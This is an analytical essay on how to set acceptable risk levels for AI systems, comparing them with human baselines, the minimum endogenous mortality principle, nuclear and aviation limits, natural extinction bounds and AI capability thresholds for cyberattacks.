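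Most of the benefit depends on that improvement. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer drove 1% of all miles, they would save about 37 lives a year. To save 1.1 million lives by 2070, the cars have to become far safer and far more common, and RAND assumes that they improve faster when more of them are on the road. Waymo's history suggests that this improvement doesn't require wide sales. The company built its safety record with a robotaxi service in a few cities, without selling cars to the public.

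A small improvement in safety is also hard to prove. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show that a car's death rate is 10% below the human one. A regulator who followed RAND's advice would therefore have to approve the car without knowing whether it was 10% safer or 10% more dangerous. Early introduction might still be the better choice if engineers could quickly fix a car that was less safe than hoped, but the regulator would need to monitor the car closely and have the power to withdraw it.

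Kalra herself did not recommend introducing the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that one crash could set off a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and thought the right point was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that he and the company had no influence on the research.

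Koopman and Widen object to using the overall risk balance as the only test. They imagine a car that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 20 of every 100 people killed are now pedestrians, the total would fall to 50, but 40 of them would be pedestrians. The car has a positive risk balance, but many people would reject it. They also describe more than 70 incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of San Francisco's firefighters. None was confirmed to have injured anyone, but blocking a fire engine endangers people who never appear in the robotaxi's crash record.

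They propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy. A positive risk balance can be one constraint, alongside limits on particular patterns of harm and a duty to obey traffic law. The UK's draft includes one such constraint, a principle that rules out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. Waymo would probably satisfy that principle on present evidence, since it reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

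### Human baselines in AI tests

Most other tasks lack records of human error as good as those for driving, so AI researchers usually create a human baseline by giving people the same test as the model. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 such baselines and concludes that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable claims that a model outperforms people. It recommends that researchers plan more carefully whom they recruit, how they run the test and how they analyse the results, and that they report all of this.

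These choices can decide the result. Suppose the hospital tests its agent against pharmacists on 100 past renewals, and the agent makes 3 mistakes and the pharmacists make 4. The difference could easily be chance. If the true error rates were 3% and 4%, the hospital would need about 5,300 renewals for each side to detect the difference reliably. The pharmacists' error rate also depends on whether they may use the drug-interaction database they have at work, how long they get for each case, and whether the hospital chose specialists or recent graduates. A careless test could make the agent look safer by making the pharmacists' job harder than usual.

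Even a well-made human baseline may measure something other than safety. For example, the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026.

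The index measures the quality of the work. A failed project may do no harm, because the client rejects it and asks someone else, while an excellent piece of software may contain a security flaw that seriously harms its users. An agent could reach 100% on the index and still cause more harm than the freelancers it replaced, or remain at 41% and cause less. To turn the index into a safety standard, researchers would have to track how both the agents' and the humans' finished projects perform in use and record what goes wrong.

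### Utah's staged review

Utah uses human judgement differently, by having physicians check an AI system's decisions while it is in use. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, a job much like that of the hospital's agent.

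The formula for miles without a death also applies to these checks. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. If there are still none after 500, it is below about 0.6%. That is good evidence against frequent mistakes, but a reaction that kills 1 patient in 50,000 would almost certainly not appear among those 500. Patients therefore depend more on the short list of mild treatments than on the review to protect them from rare harms.

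The pilot also lacks a measured human baseline. If the reviewing physician rejects 2 of the AI's prescriptions in 100, Utah learns how often one doctor disagrees with the AI, but not how often that doctor would reject prescriptions written by ordinary doctors. Utah could find out by mixing in some of their prescriptions, without telling the reviewer which are which.

The staged design is nevertheless close to what Kalra and Paddock recommended for cars. Test driving could never prove a car safe in advance, so they wanted pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

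### Agents have no equivalent of the mile

Comparing the harm rates of people and machines requires a unit of exposure, which measures how much each has done of the activity that could cause harm. Miles work for driving because people and machines both drive them, officials can estimate how many, and one mile is roughly as dangerous as another once analysts adjust for location and road type.

A general-purpose agent has nothing similar. Suppose an office worker and an agent each work for 500 hours, with these invented results:

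| | Office worker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful errors | 2 | 10 |
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Errors per 1,000 hours | 4 | 20 |

The agent makes half as many errors per task as the worker, but five times as many per hour. If the company has a fixed 1,000 tasks to do, the per-task comparison is the right one, and the agent would halve the number of errors. But agents are cheap and fast, so the company may well give the agent tasks that nobody did before, in which case total errors rise from 2 to 10.

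Driverless cars raise the same issue when they encourage people to travel more, but a large safety margin can offset the extra travel. At Waymo's reported injury rate, its cars would have to add more than 4.5 miles of new driving for every human mile they replaced before total injury crashes went up.

Tasks also differ from one another far more than miles do. Renewing one prescription is a task, and so is switching 5,000 patients to a substitute drug overnight. An evaluator could weight each task by the likelihood and severity of the harm it might do, but that requires estimating risk, which the comparison was supposed to measure. Without an agreed unit, a developer can also choose whichever one makes its agent look best.

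The problem mostly disappears when an agent has one narrow job. The unit for Nolla's AI can be a prescription, because doctors write prescriptions too, and the unit for the hospital's agent can be a patient-year of medication renewals. A developer could try to assess a general-purpose agent one job at a time, but people also use such agents for jobs that nobody has listed, and the assessment would not cover those.

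### The hospital agent against its staff

The hospital agent passes, because it causes 3 expected deaths a year and the staff cause 4. As with driving, the result depends on which humans the hospital compares it with. Suppose a third of the staff's fatal errors happen when someone is exhausted or interrupted. Staff who were always careful and competent would then cause about 2.7 deaths a year, and the agent would fail.

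The hospital could also ask how soon its own records would confirm the pass. The agent's ordinary errors cause 2 deaths a year, compared with the staff's 4. If the hospital knew the staff's rate exactly, about five years of records would give it a roughly 80% chance of showing that the agent's ordinary errors kill fewer people. But the agent does no better than the staff if the yearly chance of the shared fault is 1 in 500 or more, because its expected deaths are then at least 2 + 1,000/500 = 4 a year. Ruling out a chance that high with 95% confidence, from the agent's record alone, would take about 1,500 years without the fault.

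## Small beside the natural risk of death

Staff get tired, rivals improve their products and hospitals replace old software, so a standard based on any of them can change. The principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) instead compares a new technology with the risk of death that people face anyway. German engineers apply it to transport systems, and it gives a single yearly limit on the risk of death per person.

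### Deriving the limit

Haugen and Rausand set out the derivation. Engineers first find the age group with the lowest death rate, which in developed countries is children aged 5 to 15. They put that group's rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new system must not raise this rate significantly, and engineers allow it to add at most a twentieth:

2/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/100,000 per person per year

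The limit becomes stricter for systems whose accidents could kill many people at once.

The baseline is partly man-made. Haugen and Rausand define it as deaths from "technological facts", such as work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself projects and sport, whereas Koopman refers to existing death rates in general. On the narrower definition, a country with dangerous roads would have a higher baseline and could justify more dangerous trains. Engineers have fixed the figure at 2 in 10,000, so this doesn't change the limit in practice, but it weakens the claim that the limit comes from nature.

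### The hospital agent

Among the hospital's 200,000 patients, a risk of 1 in 100,000 comes to 2 deaths a year.

| | Deaths per year | Yearly risk per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| MEM limit | 2 | 1 |
| The agent | 3 | 1.5 |
| The agent without the shared fault | 2 | 1 |
| Hospital staff | 4 | 2 |
| The older software | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| The rival's agent | 3.5 | 1.75 |

The agent's risk is one and a half times the limit, and would only just meet it without the shared fault. The hospital can't leave the fault out of the calculation, because the stricter limit for large accidents is meant for faults like this one, which could kill 1,000 people at once. If the hospital set that stricter limit at 1 in a million, the risk from the fault alone would be five times as high.

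These figures are averages. Suppose a tenth of the patients take drugs for which a wrong dose is especially dangerous, and half of the deaths from ordinary errors occur among them. Their yearly risk from those errors is then 1 in 20,000, five times the limit.

All the alternatives fail too. But MEM applies to technical systems, so the hospital could reject both agents and the older software and go back to its staff, who cause more deaths than any of them. Stopping renewals altogether would presumably cause even more deaths, because patients need their medication. MEM ignores what a technology replaces and its benefits, so a hospital that relied on MEM alone could end up killing more people.

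### Arguments for and against the limit

The main advantage of MEM is that its limit stays the same when competitors' systems become more or less safe. Suppose an agent causes 1 death a year among the 200,000 patients and becomes 10% riskier with each release. It would exceed the limit at the eighth increase, even if every rival had become more dangerous in the meantime. Engineers can also use MEM to assess a system with no predecessor, such as an agent that switches thousands of patients to a new drug overnight. The drawback is that they have to estimate the system's total risk.

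Basing the safety limit on the death rate of children, which is the lowest, gives old people the same protection as children. Critics question this choice because many hospital patients are old. The agent would add only 0.15% to the average background risk of death, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 a year. But a limit based on each group's own death rate would be far too loose. A twentieth of 1 in 100 is 1 in 2,000, which would allow the agent to kill 100 of the hospital's patients every year.

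The choice of a twentieth is harder to defend. A twentieth is a small addition from one new technology, but twenty technologies that each used their full allowance would double the death rate of children, and fifty would raise it from 2 to 7 in 10,000. The principle therefore needs a rule for counting technologies. Counting is fairly easy for railways but very hard for AI, because one model might handle a hospital's prescriptions, a bank's customer service and a car's navigation. If each use counts as a separate system, the model gets three allowances. A company could also split one agent into five smaller ones and claim five times the allowance.

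Another problem is that the limit tightens as mortality falls. If medicine and safer roads halved the death rate of children, a strict application of MEM would halve the limit, and the hospital could allow only 1 death a year. Requiring technology to become safer because life in general has may be reasonable, since richer and healthier societies tend to expect more safety, but the same logic would loosen the limit during a war or an epidemic. Keeping the figure at 2 in 10,000 avoids both effects, but the limit is then based on past death rates rather than the risks people face today.

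### One-tenth of one percent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a similar but stricter comparison in 1986. Congress had required "adequate protection" of the public from reactors without defining it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the regulator to state its safety objectives more clearly, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). The regulator's advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980, and the final policy contained two numerical objectives:

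- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the first objective allows 5 in 10 million, which is 20 times stricter than MEM. It would allow one death every ten years among the hospital's patients. The first objective also compares accidents with accidents, and the second compares cancer with cancer, whereas MEM uses a single death rate for everything.

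The regulator argued that 0.1% was low enough for people living near a plant to have "no special concern" about it, but did not claim that anything higher would be significant. Many industry commenters preferred 1%. One industry group had proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the same as MEM. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute wanted designers to aim for 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. These two proposals differ by a factor of 1,000 although both started from risks that people already faced, so a regulator evidently can't work out what fraction of the background risk to allow from that risk alone.

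The nuclear objectives limit the risk to each person but not the total number of deaths, as the advisory committee pointed out about the cancer objective. This matters less for a power plant, because a limited number of people live within ten miles of it, but an AI agent has no such boundary. At the MEM limit, an agent with 200,000 patients causes 2 deaths a year, and one with 200 million patients causes 2,000.

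The regulator's qualitative goals did cover society as a whole. Societal risks from nuclear power should be "comparable to or less than" those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other societal risks. The policy therefore compared nuclear power both with its alternatives and with the background level of risk. A trial version from 1983 left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because nobody had a basis for measuring those risks. An AI developer that excluded risks for the same reason would have to leave out deliberate misuse, including many of the catastrophes that developers say they fear most.

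The advisory committee recommended using the goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate, because estimates of accident risk were too uncertain to settle individual cases. The goals were never a licensing test and don't replace the detailed regulations, and the regulator could treat them as only one factor in a decision about a particular plant. Because of the same uncertainty, the regulator also looked for events whose chances engineers could estimate more easily than the chance of deaths. It tried out a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance of a large-scale core melt in each reactor. The 1986 policy dropped this limit as a formal objective, but proposed for further study that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below 1 in a million per reactor each year.

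Companies now have more say in the comparison. Under Part 53, a new set of US licensing rules for reactors, applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

### The natural risk of extinction

Like HSE's limit for individual risk, MEM's basic limit would allow a technology with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people. The corresponding natural baseline for such a technology would be the chance that humanity dies out from natural causes.

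Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how high that chance could be. They could have added up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards, but that would miss any hazard nobody has thought of. They used humanity's survival so far instead. If natural extinction has a constant yearly rate *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

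e^(−*μt*)

A high extinction rate would make long survival very unlikely, so the longer humans have existed, the more of the high rates we can rule out. For example, at a yearly rate of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk probably below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
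| Older dating of modern human fossils (Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| More recently discovered fossil (Morocco) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

"Probably" here means that humanity would be less than a tenth as likely to have survived at a higher rate as at a negligible one, and "almost certainly" means less than a millionth as likely.

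An obvious objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can study its own history, so humans would find a long record of survival even if they had merely been lucky. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model of this bias, a species develops science by chance at a constant rate, and the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow that rate is. This is because, if extinction rates were very high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early and would see a short history. The bias becomes severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. They find that implausible, partly because some communities in Africa produced art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

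The bounds also fit other evidence. The typical human-like species lasted roughly 620,000 to 970,000 years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. An asteroid at least 5 km across hits the Earth about once every 6 million years.

The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Surviving 200,000 years without nuclear weapons is very little evidence that humanity will survive with them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, although they admit that this conclusion relies far more on speculation. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, his estimate implies an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000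 that year, more than four times their most cautious bound. They also caution against quickly dismissing the risks of future technologies, including artificial general intelligence.

Suppose a regulator nevertheless applied MEM's one-twentieth limit to human extinction. If the natural risk is taken as 1 in 870,000 a year, a new technology could add about 1 in 17 million a year, or some 460 expected deaths. If it is taken as 1 in 14,000, the allowance would be 1 in 280,000, or nearly 29,000 expected deaths a year. But both natural figures are upper bounds, so a twentieth of either may not be small beside the real risk. If the real risk were 1 in 100 million, for example, even the stricter allowance would be almost six times as large.

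### When nature has already run the experiment

Physicists could compare particle colliders with nature more directly. Around 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange" matter. If it had a negative charge, it could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. A positively charged strangelet should be harmless because nuclei would repel it.

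According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, an expert panel concluded that theory "firmly excluded" such a catastrophe and that empirical evidence could "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet. The empirical argument relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. They have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions like those planned at the collider. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, one should have destroyed the Moon long ago. A second group of physicists made a similar argument from how rarely astronomers see stars explode.

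Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted that the theoretical arguments were generally regarded as convincing, but objected to treating the empirical bounds as reassuring by themselves. The second group's main result was that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. With 6 billion people alive at the time, that allows up to

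0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

The panel's weakest bound, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the second group called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

The collider was not expected to kill 120 people. The bounds are upper limits, as Kent stresses, and the actual risk could well be zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. The panel had first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but it withdrew such remarks in a revised paper in response to Kent's criticism.

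The bounds also depend on how closely cosmic-ray collisions resemble those in a collider. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. One made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped. The physicists had to make assumptions about this, and the companion paper *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* warns that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the question is whether an experiment could destroy the world. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it does. The resulting risk is 1 in 10 billion, five times the panel's strictest bound of 2 in 100 billion.

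For a more suitable limit, Kent looked at British policy on nuclear waste, which called for reducing the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 1 in a million. Kent took the group at risk to be about 5 people. Keeping the expected number of deaths the same with 6 billion people at risk gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵. Counting future generations would lower it to about 1 in 10²². Kent admitted that critics may call such limits "impossibly Utopian", and that the benefits of research might justify a higher risk. But he argued that physicists could have tightened the collider bounds considerably with more research beforehand, and he wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment.

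Kent also describes a defence much closer to MEM, on which a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller, or much smaller, than the natural risks people can't avoid. Kent cites an estimate that the chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting the Earth is 1 in 100 million a year. Spread over ten years, the second group's bound comes to 1 in 500 million a year, which is a fifth of the asteroid risk but would exceed a limit set at a twentieth of it. The panel's weakest bound comes to 1 in a million a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on which natural risk the regulator picks, because it is 100 times the asteroid risk but slightly below the 1 in 870,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give for all natural causes.

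### Does AI have a natural counterpart?

No natural process has trained a neural network or released thousands of copies of one, so AI has no equivalent of the Moon, no object that has survived billions of years of exposure to the same process.

The closest natural parallel to AI may be the appearance of a more capable species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that *Homo sapiens* probably drove some other human species to extinction. That isn't reassuring, although one case can't provide a rate and AI systems differ from early humans in most respects.

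AI's own record is too short to show that the risk is low. General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without causing a global catastrophe. The formula that gives 1 in 87,000 for 200,000 years of human survival, applied to four years, rules out only a yearly risk above about 44%. Even that assumes that new models are no more dangerous than old ones, whereas cosmic rays have presumably stayed much the same.

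Natural baselines are more useful where AI would amplify an existing danger. Suppose someone claims that AI-assisted disease poses a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of extinction. The yearly risk from natural disease is at most 1 in 870,000, so AI and other modern conditions would have to raise it at least 87-fold. That is possible, since a designed pathogen might be far worse than a natural one, but almost all of the claimed risk would have to come from the human contribution. For ordinary accidents, such as the hospital's dosing errors, MEM works as well for AI as for trains, because death rates are well known and the agent's errors can be counted.

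### Whether a natural risk justifies an added one

MEM rests on the idea that people have little reason to object to a risk that is tiny compared with those they already bear. Most people wouldn't move house to reduce their yearly chance of death by 1 in 100,000. The comparison seems a sound guide to what people will notice or worry about.

The comparison with natural risk is much weaker as a justification. Children die of natural causes whether or not a company releases a new product, and any deaths the product causes are additional. A factory that leaked a poison into a town's water could not defend itself by showing that it killed fewer people than heart disease. It would need some benefit to weigh against the harm, and arguably the agreement of the people exposed.

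Living with a natural risk also doesn't mean accepting it. Doctors try to reduce child mortality, and astronomers search for dangerous asteroids so that somebody might deflect one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it potentially worthwhile to reduce natural extinction risks even though they are low. If people would pay to remove a natural risk, a company can't justify adding a similar one just because it is no larger.

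## Fixed risk limits and capability thresholds

A regulator can also set a fixed limit and hold every system to it, regardless of what the system replaces or how dangerous competing systems are. Supporters of fixed limits for AI usually point to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators set such limits decades ago.

### Numbers from other industries

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected several of these limits:

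| Source of risk | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | The death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
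| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The aviation limit is so strict that a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would expect one such failure in a century. Test flights could never confirm that an aircraft meets it, because that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, by the same calculation used for driverless cars.

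The British nuclear bands use the same numbers as HSE's limits for the public, but Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that numerical limits matter less in British nuclear regulation than the ALARP principle does. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, also sets radiation dose targets that depend on how likely a fault is. For people outside the site, the upper target is 1 millisievert for faults with an annual chance above 1 in 1,000, 10 millisieverts for those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and 100 millisieverts for rarer faults. These figures may change because ONR published its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) as a consultation draft.

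Whether the hospital's agent meets the aviation limit depends on the unit. If the agent runs around the clock, the shared fault's yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 comes to an hourly chance of

1/1,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

which is about 114 times the aviation limit. But suppose that each of the 200,000 patients needs a renewal every month. The agent then handles 2.4 million renewals a year, and the chance of the fault is about 4 in 10 billion per renewal, less than half of one in a billion. Agents have no agreed unit that would settle which figure counts.

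The limits on 1,000 deaths are already yearly, so they need no conversion. The probability of the shared fault is ten times the level that Britain treats as unacceptable for dangerous cargo, and a million times the Swiss level.

The British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so AI regulators have no single number to adopt from other industries. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, while some looked at risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving. Few worked out the costs and benefits systematically. According to ONR, the British nuclear levels also began as a comparison with other risks that society bears in return for benefits. A fixed limit is appealing partly because a company can't redo this comparison when it dislikes the result.

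### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of threshold that a company might set in advance. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack of a given size. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, at which the company must add safeguards.

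They consider risk thresholds better in principle. A company that states its limit beforehand can't wait to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. It can also measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to look for cheaper or better safeguards.

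In practice, they doubted that anyone could estimate the risks well enough (see the later discussion of catastrophic risks). There were few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge was split between companies, which knew their models, and governments, which knew more about likely attackers. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggested was to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no single person controls the final figure.

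"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and analysts expect five groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000. The company asks experts what test score would correspond to that increase, and sets its capability threshold there. The weak points are the estimate of how many groups will try and the experts' translation of risk into a test score. If 50 groups would try instead of five, the permitted increase per group falls to 1 in 500,000, and the experts would have to translate that into a test score too.

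For this reason, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of automatically blocking a release.

Anyone who sets such a limit must also say what it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. An AI developer with separate limits for several kinds of catastrophe would likewise need to check their sum. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually apply the limit to the increase that AI causes. The limit then depends on a baseline, and they warn that companies could behave recklessly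 if their baseline included the reckless systems they expected from competitors.

### Tiers by expected harm

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) tried to develop the risk side of this plan in *Risk Tiers*, which drew on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They propose sorting AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. As an illustration, they suggest that an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might not be. They leave the real cut-offs to society's tolerance for risk.

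A developer would place a system in a tier before training it, based on a forecast of its abilities. It would repeat the assessment during training, before release, and whenever the danger changed later, for instance because someone found a new way around the model's safeguards. If the tier was too high, the developer would add safeguards until the system dropped to an acceptable one. In one version, called a risk budget, the developer would choose from a list of safeguards with known costs and effects on risk. It could stop adding safeguards once the system was below the cut-off, whereas ALARP would require it to continue as long as the next safeguard was worth the cost.

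Caputo and colleagues also want a safety buffer that is wider in the higher tiers and where measurement is poorer. Suppose the cut-off for the hospital is 2.6 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that halves the chance of the shared fault lowers the agent's expected deaths from 3 to 2.5, just under the cut-off. But the true chance of the fault could be three times the estimate, in which case the expected deaths with the safeguard would be 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. A buffer large enough to cover that error would keep the agent in the higher tier.

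Where nobody can produce usable numbers, Caputo and colleagues would define the tiers by scenarios, with a fully realised disaster at the top and partial signs of it lower down. They would use capability tiers only for risks that scenarios can't handle either. Koessler and colleagues had made capability thresholds the main tool for now. The two papers share a goal and differ mostly on how soon risk estimates will be good enough. Caputo and colleagues are most hopeful about cybersecurity, because organisations already report attacks and AI will probably cause small incidents before large ones.

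### Why developers test capabilities instead

A developer can give its model a hundred hacking problems before release and count how many it solves. To estimate the risk, the developer would also have to know who will use the model, what they will attack and how well the victims can defend themselves. Most companies have chosen to measure capability, which is easier.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies' thresholds for cyber risk. OpenAI's "High" level includes any model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Microsoft's applies to a model that gives "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill. These terms leave a lot of room for interpretation, and companies often don't say what the uplift is measured against. Magic, a smaller developer, is more precise. One of its criteria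 is a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure. Almost all the thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs without probabilities.

Even a precise capability threshold doesn't account for exposure. A model gets the same test score whether ten vetted laboratories use it or anyone can download it. The score also doesn't depend on how many people want to misuse the model or how skilled they are, although Jackson and colleagues point out that a model may be far more dangerous when an expert uses it than when a novice does. Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, but the threshold doesn't measure how much risk remains after the company adds them. Caputo and colleagues also observe that a test result is only a lower bound on ability, because users may get more out of a model than its testers did.

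These omissions can also make the thresholds too strict. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold based on what a model could do may be too strict because the harm may never occur if attackers can't get access or society has strengthened its defences. Jackson and colleagues would combine abilities, attackers and defences in a Bayesian network, a model of how each uncertain factor changes the probability of the others. They illustrate the method with phishing but don't propose a threshold.

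### Common thresholds for every company

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to work out minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For deliberate misuse, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

They apply this to ten kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI. For example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year to take over a large company's network for ransom. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, adds a tenth as many attempts, of which 60% succeed at a cost of $4 million each:

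5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Adding up all ten kinds gives $67.9 billion. They then adjust this for who can use the model:

| Access to the model | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the company | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
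| The company's own staff only | less than $0.01 billion |

The model's abilities are the same in every row, so a capability threshold would treat all five cases alike. The amounts are not forecasts, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, including the assumption that vetting lets through 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 9% from the most skilled. They scaled the calculation to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

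The proposed cyber threshold uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the whole attack within a fixed computing budget in at least one of a set number of attempts. Two models from April 2026 had already crossed it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 2 successes in 10 attempts and Mythos Preview with 6 in 10, so the paper also sketches higher levels. A test with few attempts can miss a dangerous model, since one that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten.

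Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold doesn't follow from the harm calculation. They estimate that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly by helping with simpler crimes such as phishing. They defend the threshold instead by arguing that the first success marks a real change in ability, since no model had completed the attack before 2026. That makes the threshold a clear and testable warning sign, but nobody has shown that models below it are safe enough.

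They give no number for biological weapons. Setting a threshold would require estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, especially the stages that need materials and practical skill. No such estimates exist in a form that all companies could use.

The third threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself. Here they look at the pace of progress instead of harm, and combine the companies' own wording. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's is double the normal rate, which the paper takes as lasting a year. If "several" means three, both come to one extra year of progress:

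(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

The common threshold is therefore progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. To test it on Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 when Anthropic released its results 134 days later:

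(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

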